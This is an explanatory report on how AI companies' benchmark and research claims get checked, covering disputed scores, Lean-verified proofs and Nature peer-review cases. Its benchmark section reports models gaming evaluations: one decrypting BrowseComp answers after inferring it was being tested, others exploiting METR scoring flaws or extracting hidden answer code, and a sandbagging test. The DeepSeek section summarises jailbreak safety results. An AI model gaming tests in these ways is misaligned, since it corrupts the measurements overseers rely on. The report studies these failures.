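*The Leaderboard Illusion* has 13 authors, eight of whom worked at Cohere, which builds competing models and enters them in the Arena. They disclosed this and said they had started the study after noticing that the site showed Cohere's model less often than others. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2025, so it went through peer review, unlike the Arena scores it criticised.

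LMArena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to any developer. It promised to state more clearly that everyone may test several variants, and to mark which models it had retired. If a company tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. A company that tested ten variants and published one would get no label. The plan fell short of what Singh and colleagues had asked for, which was a public limit on private variants and permanent publication of every score.

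### A benchmark that OpenAI paid for

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, when the best models solved about 2%. A month later, OpenAI presented its o3 model. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in a livestream that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI had let it use a lot of computing power on each answer.

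OpenAI had also paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would keep to itself. The contract barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role without permission, which OpenAI gave only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems.

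OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10% when Epoch tested it, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI had announced a higher score. Chance cannot explain the gap, since the margin of error on the difference between two such scores is roughly seven points. The main explanation is that the announced score came from a version with more computing power than the one OpenAI later sold. Epoch also used a newer and larger set of problems, and OpenAI may have had a better harness. OpenAI's chart from December included a lower figure close to Epoch's, so the company had published both results but talked about the higher one.

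Some people suspected that OpenAI had trained on the answers. The re-test gives little support to this, because a model that had memorised the solutions should also have done well when Epoch tested it. The re-test can't rule out subtler advantages, such as using the problems to decide which version of a model to develop further.

Both scores also depended on a faulty answer key. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If a third of the answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score about 67%. In June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. All scores rose, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old scores were therefore more useful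 for comparing models than for judging how much mathematics they could do.

Epoch now discloses the funding alongside the scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, links to a conflict-of-interest statement, and gives the full prompt, the code and the limit of one million tokens per problem. (A token is a short piece of text, and models use tokens for both reasoning and answers.) In 2026, OpenAI also published advice on how outsiders should test its models and what they should report. Much of the information it recommends reporting would have explained the o3 gap immediately.

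### Why honest testers get different scores

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) lists the choices and faults that can change a score. Most can do so without anyone cheating.

The harness, the software around the model, often matters most. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyberattack exercises when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of it. A tester who leaves out this feature will underestimate the model. Reiter (2025) describes an earlier dispute over o1's score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. OpenAI reported 48.9%, but the researcher Alejandro Cuadron got only about 30% with a different harness. Reiter accuses OpenAI of gaming the test. That seems too strong if OpenAI used the harness that suited its model, but the 48.9% was not comparable with other models' scores in other harnesses.

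The token budget matters almost as much. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget on its cyberattack exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so that result was a lower bound. Even a low success rate can be a concern. If a model succeeds once in 20 attempts at $10 each, a success costs $200 on average, which many attackers could afford.

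Refusals lower a model's score without lowering its ability, so tests with safeguards on and off can give different scores that are both correct. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of biology tasks, but its safeguards make it refuse a quarter of the tasks, regardless of difficulty. It will score 45% with safeguards on, and a company that tests it with safeguards off will report 60%.

Contamination raises benchmark scores and broken tasks lower them, and SWE-bench Verified had both problems. Huxiu's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026) describes a task that GPT-5.2 could pass only by using a particular name for a setting, though the instructions never mentioned that name. The model remembered it from a later version of the software. OpenAI found signs of memorised answers in its own models and in Claude and Gemini models. It also audited 138 tasks that models kept failing and found serious faults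 in 59.4% of them. Some tasks rejected correct solutions because they differed from the original programmer's. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

Keeping a test's answers out of the training data is no longer enough to stop a model from getting them, either. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require difficult web searches. After hundreds of failed searches on one question, the model inferred that it was probably being tested, identified the test, and found and decrypted the answers to all 1,266 questions.

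Finally, a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The evaluator Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by telling it that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its behaviour was being tested, compared with none of the runs without the threat. Its correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave when it did not suspect a test.

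### How 13 hours became six

OpenAI's playbook uses METR's measurement of GPT-5.4 to show how much one scoring decision can change a result. METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model would complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and has timed skilled people on most of them. It runs the model six times on each task, then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a human needs.

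METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Reviewers then read the suspicious runs and found that in some of them the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. When METR stopped counting these runs as successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

It doesn't take many bad runs to do this. In a simplified version of METR's curve, a model with time horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

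*p* = *h* / (*h* + *t*).

On a 6.5-hour task, a model with a 13-hour horizon would succeed with probability 13/19.5, or four times in six runs, while a model with a 6.5-hour horizon would succeed three times in six. On a 13-hour task, the first model would succeed three times in six and the second two times in six. So if about one run in six on the long tasks is a false success, the estimated horizon doubles from 6.5 hours to 13.

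Counting these runs as failures could make the six-hour estimate too low, because a model that found a shortcut might have been able to complete the task as intended if there had been no shortcut. METR could instead discard the runs, but it would then lose data on the long tasks, which are the most informative.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice mattered so much that METR gave up on a single figure. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) gave these estimates:

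| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It relied instead on the general trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

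Outside measurements can also be unreliable for ordinary statistical reasons. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where most of 2025's progress took place. METR has since enlarged the set, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In March 2026, it also corrected an error in its calculations that had affected published results.

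### Comparing a company's number with an outsider's

Here are the three clearest gaps between a company's figure and an outside test:

| Claim | Company's result | Outside result | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena | 2nd place | about 32nd | Meta entered a version it had not released |
| o3 on FrontierMath | over 25% | about 10% | OpenAI's version had more computing power |
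| o1 on SWE-bench Verified | 48.9% | about 30% | Different harness |

None of these outside tests shows that the company's number was false, because the companies and the outside testers measured different things. For example, Epoch's 10% is more useful to a customer who wants to know what o3 will do at the normal price, while OpenAI's 25% is more useful to someone who wants to know what the technology can do with unlimited spending.

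For dangerous abilities, the higher number is usually the more important one, since a determined attacker will build a good harness and pay for many attempts. If a company and an outside tester both find that a model can't do something dangerous, but both used a weak harness, their agreement is very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Readers comparing two models should use scores from one tester who gave both the same tasks, tools and budget, rather than a score from each company's launch post. Even then, a shared harness can favour one company's models. OpenAI suggests its own program, Codex, as an example of a standard harness for comparing coding models from different companies. Codex is open source and many customers use it, but OpenAI has an incentive to make it work well with its own models. The rest of OpenAI's advice is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because asking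 outsiders to draw out a model's full ability will also raise its scores on dangerous tasks, which could oblige OpenAI to add safeguards or delay a release.

When a report leaves out the model version, harness and budget, readers can't tell whether a 15-point gap between the company's score and the outside score reflects exaggeration or just a different test. Treating the two scores as a range is better than averaging them.

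### Proofs that anyone can check

Mathematical claims can be much easier to check. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can verify every step. A small program accepts the proof only if each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone can download the file and run the check without trusting the author or even understanding the argument. A person still has to confirm only that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

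On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, all from a model it had not made public. One proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. A mathematician quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) said that a human with this result would get "an instant Fields Medal". The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the formal statement takes up only nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function, so a specialist can check its meaning quickly. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check.

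Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how waves focus, in every dimension. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The proof dates from 18 October and the Lean version from the next day, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. OpenAI announced this result on 26 October, together with a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, on which hundreds of papers had relied. It had checked the refutation in Lean too, but instead of publishing the proof at once, it asked three specialists to lead its verification and explanation. OpenAI also announced a result in particle physics, which had no Lean version, so experts had to start checking it by reading it.

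Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 (42%) of the 719 manuscripts in the October 6 release in Lean. Within two days, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others. Lean would have rejected a proof with such an error. Leech and colleagues regard a few repairs as normal for research at this level, but someone has to read the manuscripts without a Lean version to find their mistakes.

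### What a proof certificate leaves out

A Lean certificate establishes that a theorem is true. OpenAI was also making a claim about its model. To judge that claim, a reader would want to know how often the model fails, how much computing it used and how much help it had from people, and the proof doesn't include this information.

OpenAI published some of it separately. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Leech and colleagues report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 results as full solutions, which makes about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted. If each failed attempt also took three hours, the true cost per result is

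3 × 4,000 / 372 ≈ 32 hours.

The average cost was low for problems that specialists had failed to solve. But the zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure, so its cost can't be inferred from the average. OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure, architecture or failure rate, and that such a report "would never pass peer review". The complaint about the failure rate is unfair, since OpenAI did give the number of problems attempted. The rest is reasonable, because without the method, outsiders can't judge whether the same approach would work in subjects where no program can check the answers.

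Lean doesn't check who had an idea first, either. OpenAI had published ten earlier results in August 2026 and stated that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. The mathematician Steven Miller said a central argument in the sphere-packing result came from a paper he had co-written in 2016, and he accused the company of misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies the subject of the other result, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit, and he blamed the company's publicity instead. OpenAI corrected its announcement. A good referee might have caught this before publication, because referees are supposed to know the earlier work.

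Other complaints concern how OpenAI works with mathematicians. After the company approached several of them about an advisory board, they formed an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). AGMAI says its nine members are unpaid. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 survey replies. In it, the group asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, and defends the rule that authors should understand their papers and take responsibility for them. In a separate letter, 25 Fields medallists warned that good problems are limited and that companies were using them up as benchmarks.

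OpenAI consulted the group before the October 6 release but did not stop the testing. It argued that evaluating unreleased models on mathematics helps it develop better tools for scientists. For the later results, it tried asking outside experts to organise groups to study them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data". AGMAI respected the chosen experts but objected to giving them access before everyone else. In a statement that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on 27 October, AGMAI argued that OpenAI had no scientific reason to hold back a result once the Lean version was complete.

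## Case histories of company research in scientific journals

Outsiders usually re-test a company's claim after the company has announced it. A journal can question the company before publishing a paper and refuse to publish until it gets answers. *Nature* had this chance with four well-known AI papers, one from DeepSeek and three from Google. The referees obtained a great deal of new information about some of them, but for others the main disclosures came only after publication, when scientists complained.

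### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and let anyone download the weights. In a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company claimed that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding, and that a model could learn to reason by trial and error, without human examples of reasoning. To support the second claim, DeepSeek trained a related model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for correct final answers.

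That September, *Nature* published the reviewed version as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s own news story. This is true only of journal review, since GPT-3 passed conference review in 2020.

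The referees could download R1 and query it, which few referees of company research can do. One of them, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). But DeepSeek did not publish the training data.

The published paper and its supplement contain much more than the preprint did:

| Subject | Preprint, January 2025 | Published version, September 2025 |
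|---|---|---|
| Safety | No section | Four sets of tests, including attempts to defeat the model's safeguards |
| Contamination | No section | Filtering method, its limits, and scores on new exams |
| Training data | Rough totals | Counts by subject, and samples |
| Cost | Not stated | $294,000 |
| Rivals' outputs | Not discussed | Admission that the web data included answers from OpenAI models |

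At least one result changed too. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 71.0% to 77.9%, while R1's stayed at 79.8%.

The safety tests were the most important addition. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions on subjects such as violence, discrimination and privacy, half in Chinese and half in English, and had GPT-4o grade the answers. It then combined the questions with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The company tested R1 with and without the filter used in its own service, in which a second model reviews suspicious conversations and can withdraw an answer.

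| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The paper's main text calls the unfiltered model's safety moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for plain questions but very misleading for jailbreaks. In DeepSeek's partial defence, the figures for other companies' models include whatever filters those companies used. But anyone who downloads R1 gets it without the filter, and people had downloaded it 10.9 million times by the day the paper came out. The same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of harmful requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

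Some of this testing must have happened after R1's release, because DeepSeek compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month later, and took some scores from a public website in April. Peer review therefore led to a useful public safety report, but much too late to affect the decision to release the weights.

To reduce contamination, DeepSeek said it had deleted any training text that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test question or solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. The company admitted that the method cannot catch paraphrased questions, so tests published before 2024 might still be contaminated. It therefore also tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release. R1 scored 75%, compared with 79.8% on the 2024 exam. The difference is less than one question on a 15-question exam, so memorised answers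 probably explain little of the earlier score.

### What $294,000 paid for

The cost figure got the most attention in the press. It is the number of hours that DeepSeek used its H800 chips, multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, R1 took 41,000, and making some of the training examples took 5,000:

(101,000 + 41,000 + 5,000) × $2 = $294,000.

DeepSeek reports that it trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours. Readers can check the multiplication, which gives 101,376 chip-hours, but the number of hours comes from company records that outsiders cannot inspect.

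The $294,000 figure also leaves out most of the cost. DeepSeek built R1 on top of an existing model, V3 Base, which had cost about $6 million. The $294,000 is about 5% of the combined cost of roughly $6.3 million. That total still excludes salaries and earlier experiments on a smaller model. Scientific American explained the $6 million in its article but wrote in the subheading that DeepSeek had made the model for $300,000.

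### Whether R1 copied OpenAI's models

Soon after R1's release, the press reported that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. When the referees asked about this, DeepSeek replied that it had not trained R1 to copy reasoning examples from those models. It acknowledged that it had trained V3 Base on web pages, some of which contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included those answers on purpose.

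Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found DeepSeek's denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure, but he pointed out that other laboratories had obtained strong results with DeepSeek's method, so the company probably had no need to copy. This is decent indirect evidence, but it shows only that the method can work without copying. Someone would have to search the training data to find out what DeepSeek did.

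Outsiders can at least read what the referees asked, because *Nature* published their reports with the paper. The journal made this automatic for research papers submitted from 16 June 2025 (Nature, 2025). From 2020 until then, authors could choose whether to allow it.

### What review left open

The referees also persuaded DeepSeek to describe its model in less human terms. Kambhampati still thinks people read too much into R1's written reasoning, and the training method shows why. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Leaving aside a reward for correct formatting, a correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. The training program compared each score *r* with the scores of the whole group:

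*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.

If four of the 16 answers were correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer would get an *A* of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program would then make the model more likely to produce text like the correct answers. If all 16 were wrong, the model would learn nothing from that question.

The program credits the whole answer, including any detours and dead ends. A model can therefore learn to write long passages that look thoughtful but don't describe how it found the answer. DeepSeek concedes in its supplement that the vivid style mostly reflects its engineers' choices, and warns that it could make users trust the model too much. The main text nevertheless kept an "aha moment", in which R1-Zero interrupts itself to reconsider a step, as evidence that the model had developed new strategies. Zichen Liu and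 colleagues had already found in March 2025 that V3 Base wrote some self-correcting passages before any of this training. They could test this because DeepSeek had also released the base model's weights.

A researcher in AI governance later published a critical commentary on the paper in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, and explained the reasons in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*. The main complaint was that DeepSeek gave the number of its training examples but didn't properly explain where they came from, how it had collected them, or whether it had the rights to use them. The researcher compared this to a chemistry paper that doesn't name its reagents. The supplement names some sources, such as 5,151 problems from the programming site Codeforces, but these cover a small part of the data. Without the rest, other laboratories can try the method but cannot rebuild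 R1.

The commentary also criticised the safety tests for being static, since real attackers change their approach when one fails. Even the jailbreak tests used a fixed collection of 2,232 templates. A third criticism was that the paper does not discuss who is responsible when the model causes harm, but this seems less relevant to whether its results are correct.

Sun wanted other companies to follow DeepSeek's example. No flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google appears to have gone through peer review at a journal since then. *Nature* has published papers on narrower systems, including Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes formal mathematical proofs.

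### AlphaFold 3

Proteins work largely by attaching to other molecules, so drug designers want to know what shape a protein and a possible drug will form together. On 8 May 2024 Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins combined with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. On a standard test of 428 combinations of a protein and a small molecule, it placed the small molecule within 0.2 nanometres of its true position about three-quarters of the time, much more often than earlier methods did.

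*Nature* published the paper without the code or the weights. Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, one of the referees, had asked for the code several times without receiving it. The journal's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch for *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that in such cases the journal works with authors to give referees alternatives, such as pseudocode. Pseudocode describes a program's steps in a form that people can read but a computer cannot run.

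Other scientists could use a website, but it accepted only a short list of small molecules and users could not enter new ones, so nobody could repeat the 428-case test. The website also allowed only ten predictions a day, so one person would have needed 43 days even if every molecule had been available. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told GEN for *AlphaFold 3 angst* that colleagues were exchanging emails within an hour of publication, asking how the company could make claims that nobody could test.

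In a letter to *Nature* titled *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao, Dunbrack and seven others argued that withholding AlphaFold3's code had compromised the review, and that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. They accepted that a company may keep its inventions to itself, but said it should then announce them on its own website, without a journal's endorsement. They also accused *Nature* of applying its rules on code unequally. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by 28 May, according to Undark.

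Skipper replied that *Nature*'s policy allows exceptions and that editors consider several factors, including the risk that someone could misuse a tool in biology. In an editorial on 22 May, the journal added that publishing peer-reviewed research from private companies promotes the sharing and checking of knowledge. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece published by ASBMB, objected that nobody can verify research without the tools to do so.

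Biological risk was probably not the main reason for withholding the model. DeepMind had said that the website balanced access for researchers against commercial interests (Human Progress, *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*), and Isomorphic Labs was using the model to look for drugs. After more than 500 scientists signed the letter, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It did so on 11 November 2024 (Goddard 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*). Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but DeepMind gave the weights only to academics who applied for them.

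One good argument for *Nature*'s decision is that if it had insisted on the code, DeepMind might have published only a blog post, which would have left competitors with no pseudocode to work from. As it was, the start-up Chai Discovery released a similar model four months after the paper, and researchers at MIT released an open one in November. A group of academics and companies later built another, which Science News describes in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. The published description was clearly useful, but Wankowicz and colleagues were right that using it would take months.

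But these models could not show whether AlphaFold 3 itself worked as claimed. Testing that required the weights, and scientists found weaknesses soon after they got them. In 2025 Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and several similar models on about 2,600 combinations published after the models' training data ended. All the models did much worse on combinations unlike those in their training data. Matthew Masters and colleagues altered a protein so that a molecule should no longer attach to it, and found that AlphaFold 3 often still put the molecule in its old place. These results don't refute the original score, but they matter a lot to someone designing a new kind of drug. A referee with the code and weights could have run a smaller version of either test before publication.

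### Google's chip-placement method

A computer chip contains large blocks of memory that engineers have to arrange before they connect everything else. A poor arrangement makes the wires longer and the chip slower. In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a model trained by reinforcement learning could do this in under six hours. They wrote that its layouts were as good as those of human engineers or better, and that Google was using the method for its own AI chips, called TPUs.

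The model places one block at a time. After the last block, it receives a score based on an estimate of how good the layout is:

cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density,

where λ and γ set how much each problem counts. The lower the cost, the higher the reward. Google first trained the model on earlier chip designs, which it called pre-training, so that the model would start a new chip with some experience.

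The paper's main comparison used five blocks from a TPU. The designs were secret, so no outsider could check that comparison, and Google did not publish its code until early 2022.

Two groups then tested the method against stronger alternatives. The first, Satrajit Chatterjee and colleagues at Google, compared it with simulated annealing, a 1980s technique that makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements and occasionally accepts a change for the worse. They found that simulated annealing did as well or better. Google declined to publish their paper, saying it did not meet the company's standards, and in March 2022 it dismissed Chatterjee, who sued. A draft of the paper later leaked.

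The second group, at the University of California, San Diego, included Andrew Kahng, a leading chip design expert who had written an admiring commentary for *Nature* when the paper came out. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested Google's published code on open chip designs. Human experts, a commercial program and simulated annealing usually beat it. The group also found that the cost formula poorly predicted the quality of the finished layout.

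In September 2023 Kahng retracted the commentary. *Nature* added a note to the paper warning that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied that Cheng's San Diego group had not really tested their method. They said the group had skipped the pre-training, used half as many graphics chips as the original study and 26 programs to gather experience instead of 512, stopped some training runs too early, and tested the method on older chip technology.

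These are serious objections. A model that learns from earlier designs should do worse without them, and a result from a much smaller training run is weak evidence about the full method. But Google had made the full test impossible. It had not released a pre-trained model, so the instructions with its code gave results for training from scratch. The San Diego group could not repeat the pre-training because it was not allowed to see the TPU designs used for it.

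*Nature* closed its investigation in September 2024. It removed the warning and published an addendum in which Google's researchers explained the pre-training in more detail. Google also released a model pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, more than three years after the paper was published. *Nature* published no report of its investigation, so readers cannot tell how it weighed the failed replications against the authors' reply.

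The paper therefore remains in *Nature*, with its addendum, and Kahng's commentary remains retracted. The dispute continued after the investigation. In November 2024 Igor Markov, who worked for the chip-software company Synopsys, published a critical review of the evidence in a computer-science magazine. His objections included that the method had started from positions worked out by a commercial program. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that these positions were unnecessary and did not improve the results. Markov's employer sold competing software, and Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a chip-design company, so both sides have a stake in the dispute.

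The best evidence for the method is that Google keeps using it, which would be unlikely if it harmed the company's chips. Google reports that the model placed 25 blocks in its sixth-generation TPU, with wires 6.2% shorter than in layouts by human experts. Google's continued use shows that the method is useful inside the company, where engineers can correct its output, but not that it beats simulated annealing with the same computing time. To test that, independent researchers would have to run both on the same modern designs, with full pre-training and a limit on computing time agreed in advance.

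### Google's breast-screening study

On 1 January 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues, mostly at Google, reported in *Nature* that an AI system could detect breast cancer in X-ray images better than radiologists. They tested it on scans from 25,856 women in Britain and 3,097 in the United States. Compared with doctors' original decisions, the system reduced false alarms by 1.2 percentage points in Britain and 5.7 in the United States, and missed cancers by 2.7 and 9.4 points. It also outperformed all six radiologists in a separate comparison.

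Google did not release the system or its training code, so readers had only a written description and the results. According to the paper, releasing the code was not feasible because it depended heavily on internal tools and hardware.

That October Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues objected in *Nature* that nobody else could check the results, because the description left out settings that strongly affect how a model learns, such as the learning rate (how far the model adjusts itself after each batch of examples). They did not claim that the results were wrong. The system combined three models, and they listed the missing settings for each. They accepted that patient privacy can prevent researchers from sharing scans, but did not think this justified withholding the code, which contains no patient data. Haibe-Kains later signed the AlphaFold 3 letter.

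McKinney and colleagues replied in the same issue. They published an addendum with many of the missing settings and argued that a competent specialist could now build on their work. Other researchers could apply for access to the scans in the British image database, but a licence prevented Google from sharing the American ones. The team still refused to release the system, arguing that people might use an unregulated medical product on patients, that liability law was unsettled, and that companies need to earn something from such inventions.

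The worry about patients is reasonable, but Google could have addressed it without giving the system to everyone. For example, an independent hospital could have run the system on its own scans under an agreement that barred any use in treatment. The addendum helped show whether someone else could train a similar system, but even with every setting, the new system would not be the one that had outperformed the six radiologists. An outsider with permission to use the British scans still could not test the original system on them.

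### Before and after publication

| Paper | What outsiders could run at publication | What the company released later | What it still withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | The whole model | Little more | Most training data |
| AlphaFold 3 | A limited website | Code, and weights for academics, after six months | Weights for commercial users |
| Chip placement | Nothing | Code after about seven months, a pre-trained model after three years | The TPU designs |
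| Breast screening | Nothing | Training settings after nine months | The system and its training code |

DeepSeek's referees got their answers while the journal could still reject the paper. Critics obtained the code, weights or settings for Google's three papers only after the papers had passed review, when *Nature* had much less leverage. *Nature* could have asked for most of this material during review. Dunbrack did ask for it then, but *Nature* accepted the paper anyway.

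Access also affected what people argued about afterwards. Since anyone can run R1, critics have concentrated on its training data and on what its written reasoning means, and few dispute that it is good at mathematics. Experts still disagree about the central claim for the chip-placement method five years later, and better referees could not have settled it without the secret designs.

In these four cases, the referees mostly asked for text, numbers and code. Public accounts of the reviews do not describe any referee independently repeating a company's main experiment. Only R1's referees clearly had the means to try, and they could not repeat the training. Because reviewers disagree so much, other referees might have asked for different things.

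These four papers became famous because the systems were important or because scientists protested, and all appeared in *Nature*, so they don't show how often companies refuse to share code with referees or how often a reviewed claim later fails. Researchers could now measure at least the first, because *Nature* publishes the referee reports for all newer papers. They could collect every one of these papers that is about AI and has company authors, then count how often a referee asked to run the system and how often the company agreed.

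## What staff, companies and outside researchers say about publishing and access

Anyone can now read what the referees asked for when *Nature* publishes a paper, but outsiders rarely find out when a company decides not to publish one. They learn about such decisions mostly from employees who talk to journalists, usually anonymously, and from the companies' replies. Much of the evidence about how companies treat outside testers comes from the testers. A few credible witnesses can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is, because people with a grievance are more likely to talk.

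### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarised the story, researchers now needed several approvals before publishing and had to hold certain papers back for six months. The embargo covered strategically sensitive work on generative AI.

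Six months is not long by academic standards. A paper submitted to NeurIPS in May does not appear at the conference until December. But most AI researchers post a preprint first, and six months is a big head start when leading companies release new models every few weeks.

A more serious allegation was that DeepMind held papers back because of their findings. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said it withheld work that showed Google's models performing worse and work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models. The specific examples in the *Financial Times* story came from one current employee, who said DeepMind had stopped a paper about ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind replied that it does not block papers on security flaws and routinely publishes them.

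Some evidence supports that reply. In November 2023, researchers at DeepMind and several universities showed that ChatGPT would reveal pieces of its training data if a user told it to repeat a word forever. So DeepMind allowed at least one paper that was embarrassing to a rival, though perhaps before it tightened the rules. If companies do hold back criticism of each other, competition will expose fewer false claims than economic models predict.

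DeepMind officially responded that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research. This statement and everything the scientists described could both be true.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, a *Fortune* article (Nolan, 2026), reports a possible link between the rules and staff departures. The data company Zeki found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter rules. DeepMind did not comment on the findings.

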